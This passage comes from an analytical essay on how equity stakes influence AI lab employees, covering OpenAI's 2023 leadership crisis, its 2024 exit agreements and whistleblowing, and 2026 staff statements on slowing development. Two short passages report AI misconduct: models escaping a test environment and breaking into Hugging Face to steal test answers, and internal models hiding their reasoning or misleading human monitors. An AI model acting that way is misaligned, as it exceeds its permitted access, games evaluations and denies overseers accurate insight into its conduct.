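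Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation. She testified that she signed only because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. In the account republished by Sarkari Forms, she said Altman's return had seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness to help show that Altman had abandoned OpenAI's mission. Her explanation for supporting his return was not especially useful to them, which makes it more believable. Sutskever still had billions of dollars in OpenAI when he testified, so he had more reason to present himself as its defender. Both were recalling events from more than two years earlier.

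The testimony of these two senior or safety-minded people shows that someone could distrust Altman, or care a great deal about safety, and still sign for reasons that had little to do with loyalty. Two people cannot represent all 747 signers, but their testimony also helps explain why so many recent recruits signed, since a person with no vested units could still lose a job, a team and an unusual chance to work on advanced AI.

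This kind of fear can spread by itself, like the worker runs that Hoffmann and Vladimirov describe. Each new signature made a mass departure look more likely, which gave the next person more reason to think only Altman's return could save the company. Staff who did not want to leave could therefore increase the danger by threatening to.

Employees' fear that OpenAI would collapse is very hard to separate from a wish to protect their equity, because a collapse would have destroyed both the research and the money. An employee who said "I didn't want the company to fall apart" might have meant colleagues, research, $10 million of units, or all three. Employees themselves may not have known which mattered most to them.

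Staff on work visas could provide another test. Those who might have to leave the United States if they lost their jobs had a strong reason to fear OpenAI's collapse, even if they held very little equity. They should have been reluctant to threaten resignation before Microsoft promised them jobs, and much more willing afterwards. Nobody appears to have published the signers' visa status, so this is only a prediction.

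### What the mission required

Staff who believed in the mission could have sided with either Altman or the board. During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy the company, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

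Toner's view follows from OpenAI's founding documents, which put benefit to humanity above the survival of any company. Hetzner notes in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (2023) that staff had pledged to put OpenAI's Charter before their financial stakes. But an employee could keep that pledge and still think Toner was wrong, because if OpenAI's researchers all moved to Microsoft, they would keep developing AI there without a nonprofit board above them.

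Campbell reasoned this way. For her, the mission and the value of OpenAI's equity both favoured Altman's return, so her signature alone does not show which mattered to her. Her later conduct is more informative. When OpenAI told her in 2024 that it was dissolving her team, she could have looked for another job there, but she left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted.

### Whether the letter was a vote for speed

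Altman and some directors had disagreed about how fast to develop and sell AI, according to the South China Morning Post's sources. Shear had long favoured a more cautious approach, and the directors chose him partly because he took the dangers of AI seriously. An employee who wanted faster development could therefore have had good reason to sign.

The directors later testified mostly about Altman's honesty and his treatment of the board, and their complaints about safety reviews were part of this. The directors did not tell staff that they were dismissing him to slow OpenAI down, so even if employees were choosing between a faster and a slower lab, most could not have known it. The employees' letter also does not show that they would have accepted a dangerous release to protect their equity.

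The directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which might have reduced racing more directly. In his deposition, Sutskever said the merger was proposed that weekend and would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed it, although OpenAI had been open to such mergers in 2019, and he remembered the other directors, particularly Toner, as much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended, apparently before staff began signing the letter, so their signatures are not evidence of how they would have reacted to a merger.

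The letter still affected who would oversee safety. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist, joined it. Campbell testified that she worried because the new directors lacked similar safety experience. Nadella, who had suggested candidates and objected to others, told the court that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Staff could help remove directors who might have slowed development just because they wanted OpenAI to survive, even if they did not want faster development. Nearly all of them had equity that depended on the company's survival.

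## The 2024 dispute over cancelling the equity of former staff

People who had left OpenAI by November 2023 also held equity in it, and their contracts gave the company several ways to take it back. Few outsiders knew this until 17 May 2024, when the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also could not disclose that they had made the promise. Former employees who shared the board's doubts about Altman therefore had a strong financial reason to keep quiet while their old colleagues campaigned for his return.

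### What departing staff had to sign

When staff received equity units from OpenAI, they agreed to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, even vested ones. In an ordinary release, a departing employee promises not to sue, usually in return for extra pay. Someone who noticed the condition on joining would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

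The release that OpenAI used in 2024 came with no extra pay. Under clause 1, employees who signed kept the units that had already vested. An engineer with $5 million of vested units would have to give up some rights to keep them, and could lose them all by refusing.

In clauses 5 to 7, the engineer gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims over unpaid wages, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, and claims the engineer did not yet know about. The engineer could still give information to government agencies, but agreed not to take any money an agency might win on the engineer's behalf.

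In clause 14, the engineer agreed not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's directors, officers and equity holders, so read literally, it may have protected investors such as Microsoft. The engineer could still obey a court order or join colleagues in legally protected complaints about working conditions, but probably could not tell a reporter that managers had rushed a safety test.

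Clause 12 made a wide range of business information confidential, from trade secrets to staffing and "philosophies", unless the chief operating officer agreed in writing to its release. Clause 10 made the agreement's own terms secret too, so the engineer could discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of these people told anyone else. This secrecy probably helps explain how the practice lasted from 2019 to 2024 without becoming public.

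The engineer could lose the equity even after signing. If OpenAI proved that the engineer had broken the agreement, clause 11 entitled it to recover damages, legal costs and the units themselves. Someone who signed in 2024 and criticised the company in 2030 could lose any units they hadn't sold. Clause 20 sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

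The grant agreements allowed 60 days, but OpenAI's release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. Piper obtained hundreds of pages of documents for a second report in Vox. She described how one employee asked for another week and was told that the deadline was seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

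A court might have refused to enforce some of this. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A contract also usually requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people units they had already earned. But a former employee who tested that argument in court would have risked losing the units and facing a large legal bill.

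### Other ways to make equity worthless

One former employee refused to sign the first set of documents and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This was a serious threat because tender offers were almost the only way to sell PPUs.

If the engineer with $5 million of units could not sell them for ten years, the units would be worth about $540,000 today at the 20% annual discount that Brockman applied to unsellable stock in 2016. The engineer would lose nearly 90% of their value even though OpenAI had not cancelled any of them.

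Under the agreements governing the units, OpenAI could also reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. This made the reason for a dismissal very important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, described the decision as retaliation for raising concerns. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts that the main official reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but the agreements let OpenAI cancel a dismissed employee's equity in either case.

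Some former employees also worried about OpenAI's power to buy them out at "fair market value", because they had to report that value to the tax authorities as $0 whenever they received units, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The $0 figure was probably a tax convention for rights to future profits, not an estimate of what a buyer would pay. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at $0, but former employees had only its word that it wouldn't do so in the future.

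### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast the progress of AI. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he urged Altman in 2023 to put more effort into safety and less into improving models. Altman seemed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change. He resigned in April 2024, telling colleagues that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

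Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose vested equity that he valued at about $1.7 million. TIME puts the value at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that the equity had made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Using his $1.7 million figure, the family would have had at most about $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it.

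He told the same discussion that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing left him free only to express opinions and discuss things that were not secret. Another participant asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. One reply was that a secret promise not to criticise a leading lab should disqualify a person from senior jobs in AI policy, so for someone with his career the freedom to criticise was more valuable than it seemed.

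He later told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed this. A former employee who had signed the non-disparagement agreement would have risked their equity by raising the claim, whether or not it was true.

Kokotajlo's choice is weak evidence of what a typical employee would do. He thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and few people who believe that would put much weight on their savings. Most former employees whose cases Piper examined gave in to the pressure.

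### OpenAI's reply

After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, since her sources thought it was. A spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said it should never have been there. He wrote that he had not known about it and was embarrassed. He added that the company had already been correcting its paperwork for about a month, and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

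The strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. It promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and to release former staff from the ones they had signed, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. This exception most likely affected senior people who had negotiated their own departures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a message on 23 May assured former employees that OpenAI would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

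If that assurance covered everyone, Kokotajlo kept his units after all. When he refused to sign, though, he had to assume that he wouldn't.

The claim that executives did not know is harder to accept. Altman's signature appears three times on the 2023 agreement that gave OpenAI its powers over vested units. Kwon signed an exit letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language, and the release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read, so the signatures don't prove that Altman was lying. But the staff who were still insisting on a seven-day deadline that spring must have known about the threat, and nobody had told them to stop.

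### Who could sell, and how much

OpenAI's promises in May covered cancelling equity but not access to tender offers. Later that month, one former employee wrote to ask the company whether it would ever exclude people from a sale. He had not received an answer when CNBC spoke to him in June.

At that time OpenAI treated former employees worse than current ones. In at least two sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million, and former employees usually had to sell months later. Someone with $10 million of units could therefore sell everything in one sale while still employed, but would need five sales after leaving, and OpenAI aimed to hold about one a year.

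People who had joined competitors could not take part in the official sale and had to deal directly with OpenAI or a buyer it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced Microsoft deals. That is a reasonable concern about a rival's employees, but it does not explain the lower limit for someone who had left to teach or retire.

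An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former staff had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. This may well be true, but the complaints were mostly about who was eligible, how much they could sell and when.

Later in June OpenAI changed its rules. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, people at competitors could take part in the same sales as everyone else, and OpenAI would stop enforcing its power to buy out units at fair market value. If staff offered more equity than investors wanted, current employees would still sell first. OpenAI applied these rules in the SoftBank sale that December.

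Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that it had never tied them to vested equity. The terms had appeared in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### Why an unused threat can keep people quiet

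Equity may discourage people from criticising the company, both because they can gain when their work raises the share price and because they can forfeit their equity by speaking out. The amounts at stake in the two cases are very different.

Kokotajlo's $1.7 million in equity was about 0.002% of OpenAI at its $86 billion valuation. If he had published a criticism that reduced the company's value by $100 million, his equity would have lost about $2,000 in value. If OpenAI had cancelled the equity in response, he would have lost all $1.7 million, or 860 times as much. The free-rider problem therefore does little to weaken a threat to cancel equity, because the holder would lose the whole stake even if nobody paid attention to the criticism.

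A threat to cancel former staff's equity if they criticise OpenAI may make racing easier, because people outside the company hear less about the risks from those who know it best. It does not favour speed in itself, since someone who complained that OpenAI was moving too slowly could also lose their equity.

OpenAI's defence was that it had never carried out the threat. To see why this is not very reassuring, suppose a former employee speaks only if

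b > p × E

where b is the dollar value they place on being free to criticise the company, p is the chance that it would cancel their equity for doing so, and E is the value of that equity. With $1.7 million at stake, even a 5% chance of cancellation means an average loss of $85,000. A person who values the freedom at $20,000 will keep quiet unless they think the chance is below about 1.2%. With $10 million at stake, the chance would have to be below 0.2%.

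Most people would be more cautious than this, because a small chance of losing 85% of their wealth is much worse for them than a certain loss equal to the average. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. Someone with $2 million who felt that way would pay up to about $181,000 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $1.7 million.

Now suppose 100 people leave, and each values speaking at the same $20,000 and believes there is a 5% chance of losing $1.7 million. All of them sign and keep quiet. The company never cancels anyone's equity, because nobody gives it a reason to. Its record would be the same whether it would have punished every critic or none, so even if OpenAI's statement were true, former employees could learn almost nothing from it about what would happen if they spoke.

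The threat also grows with the company's valuation. Ignoring dilution and any cap, units worth $1.7 million at the $86 billion valuation would have been worth nearly $17 million at the $852 billion valuation of August 2026. A former employee who still saw a 1% chance of losing them would have faced an expected loss of about $170,000, twice as much as in the 5% example, despite trusting OpenAI much more. OpenAI's 2024 promises therefore had to reduce people's fears a great deal just to keep the threat from growing.

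### Stock options and whistleblowing at other companies

The best-known evidence that equity can keep ordinary employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined companies that had faced legal action over allegedly false financial statements. If managers use options to buy silence, they should grant more of them during the misreporting. Call and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones and with the same companies in other years.

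The sample covered 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They granted 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). From the start of the misreporting to its discovery, options for ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

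Options suit this purpose because they lose value so quickly. Suppose a company's false accounts have pushed its share price up to $15, and an employee has options to buy shares at $10. If the truth comes out and the price falls to $9, a shareholder loses 40%, but the employee's options, which were worth $5 each, become worthless to anyone who has to exercise them that day.

In a published discussion of the paper, Richard Sloan calls its evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Managers who inflate a share price may grant more options because optimistic staff find them attractive, not because they want to silence anyone. A lack of whistleblowers might also mean that few employees knew about the fraud. All 663 companies ended up in court, so the sample leaves out any fraud that staff kept hidden.

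*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* gives one reason equity might encourage whistleblowing, which is that long-term shareholders should want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. But the paper also cites a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. Staff who can sell soon have less reason to care what happens when the truth comes out later.

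These findings suggest that equity could discourage staff at AI labs from giving warnings even without an exit agreement. They are weaker evidence of how strong the effect would be. Anthropic's options behave almost like shares, so bad news would not wipe them out as suddenly. Its staff would also be warning about a danger to the public, which they might find harder to ignore than false accounts, though it may be much harder to prove.

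### What the law protects

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to interfere with the vested equity of people who criticized them over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to let them go public if other routes failed. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, even though the company had promised two weeks earlier not to cancel anyone's equity.

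Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, told The New York Times that traditional whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal activity. A lab can take a serious risk without breaking any law. An engineer who reported falsified financial accounts might therefore have had more protection than one who reported that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The next month, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements had discouraged staff from contacting regulators and made them give up rewards for doing so. The SEC prohibits companies from obstructing people from reporting possible violations of securities law, and it pays successful informants 10% to 30% of penalties that exceed $1 million. On a $20 million penalty, an informant could receive $2 million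 to $6 million, enough to replace the equity that many people would have lost.

The 2024 release only partly supports this complaint. It expressly allowed people to give information to federal agencies. But an employee could easily have read clause 5 as giving up a reward, though a lawyer might reply that the SEC brings cases on its own behalf, not the informant's. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

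California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects more than reports of illegal activity. Developers of the most advanced models can't punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent these reports. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company.

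SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might not qualify. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public, so Kokotajlo's decision to criticise OpenAI openly would probably have been just as risky under the law.

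U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or dangers to public safety, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. It too mainly covers reports to the government or within a company.

None of these measures would fully address a company's power to decide who can sell. A company that wanted to punish a critic could lower the limit for all former employees, and its motive would be hard to prove. This problem has become much smaller at Anthropic since the listing.

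### Giving equity away

OpenAI's control over transfers also affected people who wanted to donate their equity instead of selling it. The company had sometimes held "donation rounds", in which current employees could give vested equity to charity. In 2024 it indicated that future rounds would probably exclude former employees and might not happen at all, and the new sales rules that June did not settle the matter.

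Staff had a tax reason to donate units directly rather than sell them first. An employee who sells $1 million of equity that cost them almost nothing, and pays 37% in tax, has $630,000 left to give. If they donate the equity itself, the charity may receive the full $1 million, and the employee may also get a tax deduction.

The wait frustrated many of them. Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reported in November that the company would let current and former employees with eligible shares take part in a new donation round. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) puts the delay at about 18 months from when staff first heard that a round would follow the sale to SoftBank, although the sale itself was only 11 months earlier.

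The delay may have made the donations larger, since OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled between the SoftBank sale and October 2025. But donors could not have counted on that, and any charity that needed the money in 2024 went without it. Employees who wanted to give away their financial interest in OpenAI had to keep it in the meantime.

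## What staff with large stakes have said and done about slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement about slowing AI development. Some of them had billions of dollars at stake in development continuing quickly. Their signatures would be good evidence against the idea that money drives staff to race if signing had required a sacrifice, but the signatories asked for very little.

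### What the July statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Its signers thought the world might need to buy time, but said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

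The signers wanted governments to make a slowdown possible in case the world later needed one. They did not ask for binding limits on all companies or ask their own employers to hold back. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. None of the three called for their own company to stop alone.

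Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the signers had understated the danger. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, replied that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures. That is probably true, which makes the signatures weak evidence of how many staff would support an actual slowdown.

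### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from its first day, counted 1,134 signers. Almost half worked at Anthropic. That evening Andrew Trask compared the latest signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
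| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough, because LinkedIn doesn't check where people work. OpenAI had only about 4,000 employees in 2025, so its LinkedIn total may be much too high. If it had 7,000 staff by July 2026, 5% of them signed. More people signed later, bringing the total to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

In November 2023, by contrast, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The difference fits the idea that people with equity will unite much more readily to rescue their company than to slow it down. But OpenAI seemed to be days from collapse in 2023, and nothing so urgent depended on the 2026 statement. According to Mowshowitz, the statement's organisers also seem to have focused on senior staff. Many others may never have seriously considered signing.

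Well-known researchers and executives signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Fore puts Amodei's stake at about $19.9 billion. These signatures are evidence against the simplest version of the money explanation, that equity makes people oppose any talk of slowing down, because the largest holders should then have been the least likely to sign.

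Signing carried little career risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have signed before they knew their employer approved.

### Why a limit on every lab costs a shareholder less

A lab that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that keep going. If every lab pauses at once, each can keep its customers and go on selling its existing models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the economic term for a situation where each side does better by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if they did.

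Suppose a lab that pauses alone for six months loses 20% of its value. An employee with a $44 million stake loses $8.8 million. If every lab pauses for those six months, the main cost to shareholders is that profits arrive half a year later. For investors who expect to earn 10% a year, the lab's value falls by

1 − 1/1.1^0.5 ≈ 4.7%

and the employee loses about $2 million. The loss could be smaller still if the labs saved money on training.

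An employee who cared only about money would dislike both kinds of pause, so there would be no dilemma. The dilemma appears when the employee also cares about safety. Suppose the employee values the reduction in risk at $1 million if one lab pauses and $3 million if both do. Suppose also that a lab gains 10% in value when it continues while its rival pauses. The employee's overall gain or loss is then:

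| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Own lab continues | $0 | +$5.4 million |
| Own lab pauses | −$7.8 million | +$1 million |

The employee is better off if their own lab continues, whatever the rival does, but would rather see both labs pause than neither. So they have good reason both to sign *Pacing the Frontier* and to oppose a pause by their own employer.

An employee with no equity might do the same because they think a pause by one lab would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Outside experts told Nolan that this was why they wanted the same rules for every company at the same time. We therefore can't tell from the July statement who was protecting their shares and who thought a lone pause would be useless.

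A shared limit might also cost shareholders much more than 5%. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October registration statement, the company's business plan centers on "closing the loop" (using AI to build better AI), and the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed. The July signers wanted the world to be able to slow down this same work. If investors have paid for years of rapid growth from automated research, a long limit on that research would hurt Anthropic's share price even if every lab had to obey. Staff who supported such a limit once it was a real proposal would give up far more than they did by signing in July.

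### What the companies have done alone

OpenAI has stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. In July it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

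The pause is a weak test of whether money drives decisions. The research model was never meant for sale, and another break-in could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to lawsuits, so shareholders also had reason to want the problem fixed. Altman, who described the pause, holds no OpenAI equity.

An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, to allow time for more security work. The company added that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". But Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but thinks any further measures have to apply across the industry.

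These positions are compatible, because a lab can delay one model to fix a particular weakness and still refuse to fall behind for a year. People with equity can accept the short delay much more easily, since it may prevent an accident that would cost them more.

### The warnings of November 2026

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or misled human monitors about it.

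Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. This is a good objection to the internal-use proposal, because a lab that stopped releasing its best models could still use them to develop the next ones, and so might race just as fast out of public view. It could also sell products made with those models, which would protect much of the value of staff equity.

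Stopping training would cost employees far more. Some favour it anyway, which is good evidence that a large stake doesn't determine everyone's opinion. But they may be few, and some may be recent recruits with little equity.

Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. At Anthropic, though, ordinary staff have a large interest in those profits too. Fore's figures imply that employees' stakes total about $232 billion, compared with about $139 billion for the seven co-founders, although each founder has far more to lose than a typical employee.

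It is hard to tell whether the warnings cost staff money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on Friday 20 November and at $81.91 the following Tuesday, when Mills's report appeared. An employee with an average holding would have lost about $3.7 million on paper between those dates. Many other things could have caused the fall, and the price had more than recovered by 2 December. Investors may have doubted that the staff's fears would slow the company down. Still, the people who spoke to Axios could not have known how the market would react, so any who held shares took some financial risk by talking.

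### Brockman's private notes

The best-known evidence on the other side is in Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017, where he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI was still a nonprofit then, and nobody there held equity in it. The notes became public in January 2026 as evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

Brockman was writing for himself, so the notes are more believable than anything he might tell a reporter. They show that personal wealth was on his mind while OpenAI's leaders were deciding whether to create a for-profit. But he was thinking about how to escape Musk's control and who should lead the organisation, not whether to release a dangerous model, so the question is not direct evidence of racing.

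Elsewhere in the notes, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by turning it into a company without him. OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of quoting the notes selectively. The fuller context makes Brockman look more conflicted and less greedy, but it doesn't remove the question about $1 billion.

A for-profit company could provide both personal wealth and the money for computers that OpenAI needed to compete with Google, so someone who wanted either had a reason to support it. Brockman may sincerely have believed that the change was good for the mission, and the prospect of becoming a billionaire may have made him less likely to question that belief. One founder's notes can't show how common this was among staff.

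### Do pledges to give the money away weaken the stake?

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

A founder with $19.9 billion who keeps the pledge will have about $4 billion left after giving about $16 billion to charity. If Anthropic's share price halved before the money was given, those amounts would fall to about $2 billion and $8 billion. The founder could still live in the same way, so most of the harm would fall on the causes the founder wanted to support.

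Donation matching can make a donor care even more about the share price. Anthropic offered to match early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later reduced this to one to one, on up to a quarter. The table shows what a 10% fall in the share price would cost an employee with $44 million of equity who pledged as much as possible, assuming the match's value moves with the share price.

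| Terms | Loss to the employee | Loss to charity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $4.4 million | $0 | $4.4 million |
| Half pledged, three-to-one match | $2.2 million | $8.8 million | $11 million |
| A quarter pledged, one-to-one match | $3.3 million | $2.2 million | $5.5 million |

The early employee has given up half of their personal stake. But if they value a dollar for charity as much as a dollar for themselves, a fall in the share price hurts them two and a half times as much as it would have without the pledge. Pledges therefore give employees less personal financial reason to want a high share price, but more reason to want one for the sake of charity.

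The unselfish reason has limits that the selfish one may not have. Someone who plans to fund AI safety research would defeat their own purpose if they raised the money by making AI more dangerous, so they should oppose a reckless launch even if it would double their donation. But they can persuade themselves that the good their money will do outweighs a risk that is hard to measure.

Donating shares early reduces the conflict of interest more than pledging to donate them later. A donor who has only promised shares still has a reason to care about their price. Once a charity has received and sold the shares, the donor can no longer increase the gift by helping the company grow.

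### What Class E shares let staff do

Anthropic's employees also have a vote that doesn't depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public in its listing.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
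| A | The public, staff and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | No | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | "Certain limited matters" |

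An employee's ordinary Class A shares carry almost no power. Even if every employee and outside investor voted together, the founders could outvote them with a single Class F share. According to Zinner, who draws on the final prospectus, this general vote elects only three directors. The Trust elects the other four through its separate rights, though one of those choices needs additional approval.

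Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, so the Trust itself appears to be one of the "certain limited matters" on which Anthropic lets Class E shares vote. According to loops, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no such power before the listing, so any right they had to end the Trust probably came from an unpublished agreement.

Suppose the directors the Trust appointed voted to delay a model for a year, and the share price fell by 20%. Each founder would lose about $4 billion and the average employee $8.8 million. The trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, would lose nothing. The people able to overrule the Trust would therefore have the most to gain from doing so. This is a serious weakness in a body that Anthropic created to be independent of financial interests.

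But employees could also refuse to help the founders overrule the Trust in order to race. The founders would have to persuade them, and many joined because they were worried about AI. Class E shares could then protect the Trust if enough employees were willing to vote against their own financial interests. Nothing like this has happened yet, so nobody knows how they would vote.

The founders may also lose control over time. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but describes it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, so staff have no direct say in whether the trustees later focus more on safety.

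### Departures after the listing

If equity has been keeping worried employees at Anthropic, some of them will probably leave once they can sell. By 5 December 2026 the shares had been trading for only 16 days, and nobody appears to have published a count of resignations since the listing. Even a complete count would be weak evidence so soon, because most people take months to decide to change jobs.

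The lock-up also limits what the first departures could show, because most staff could sell only 10% of their holdings at first. Even after the lock-up ends, someone with $10 million still to vest will have almost as much reason to stay as before.

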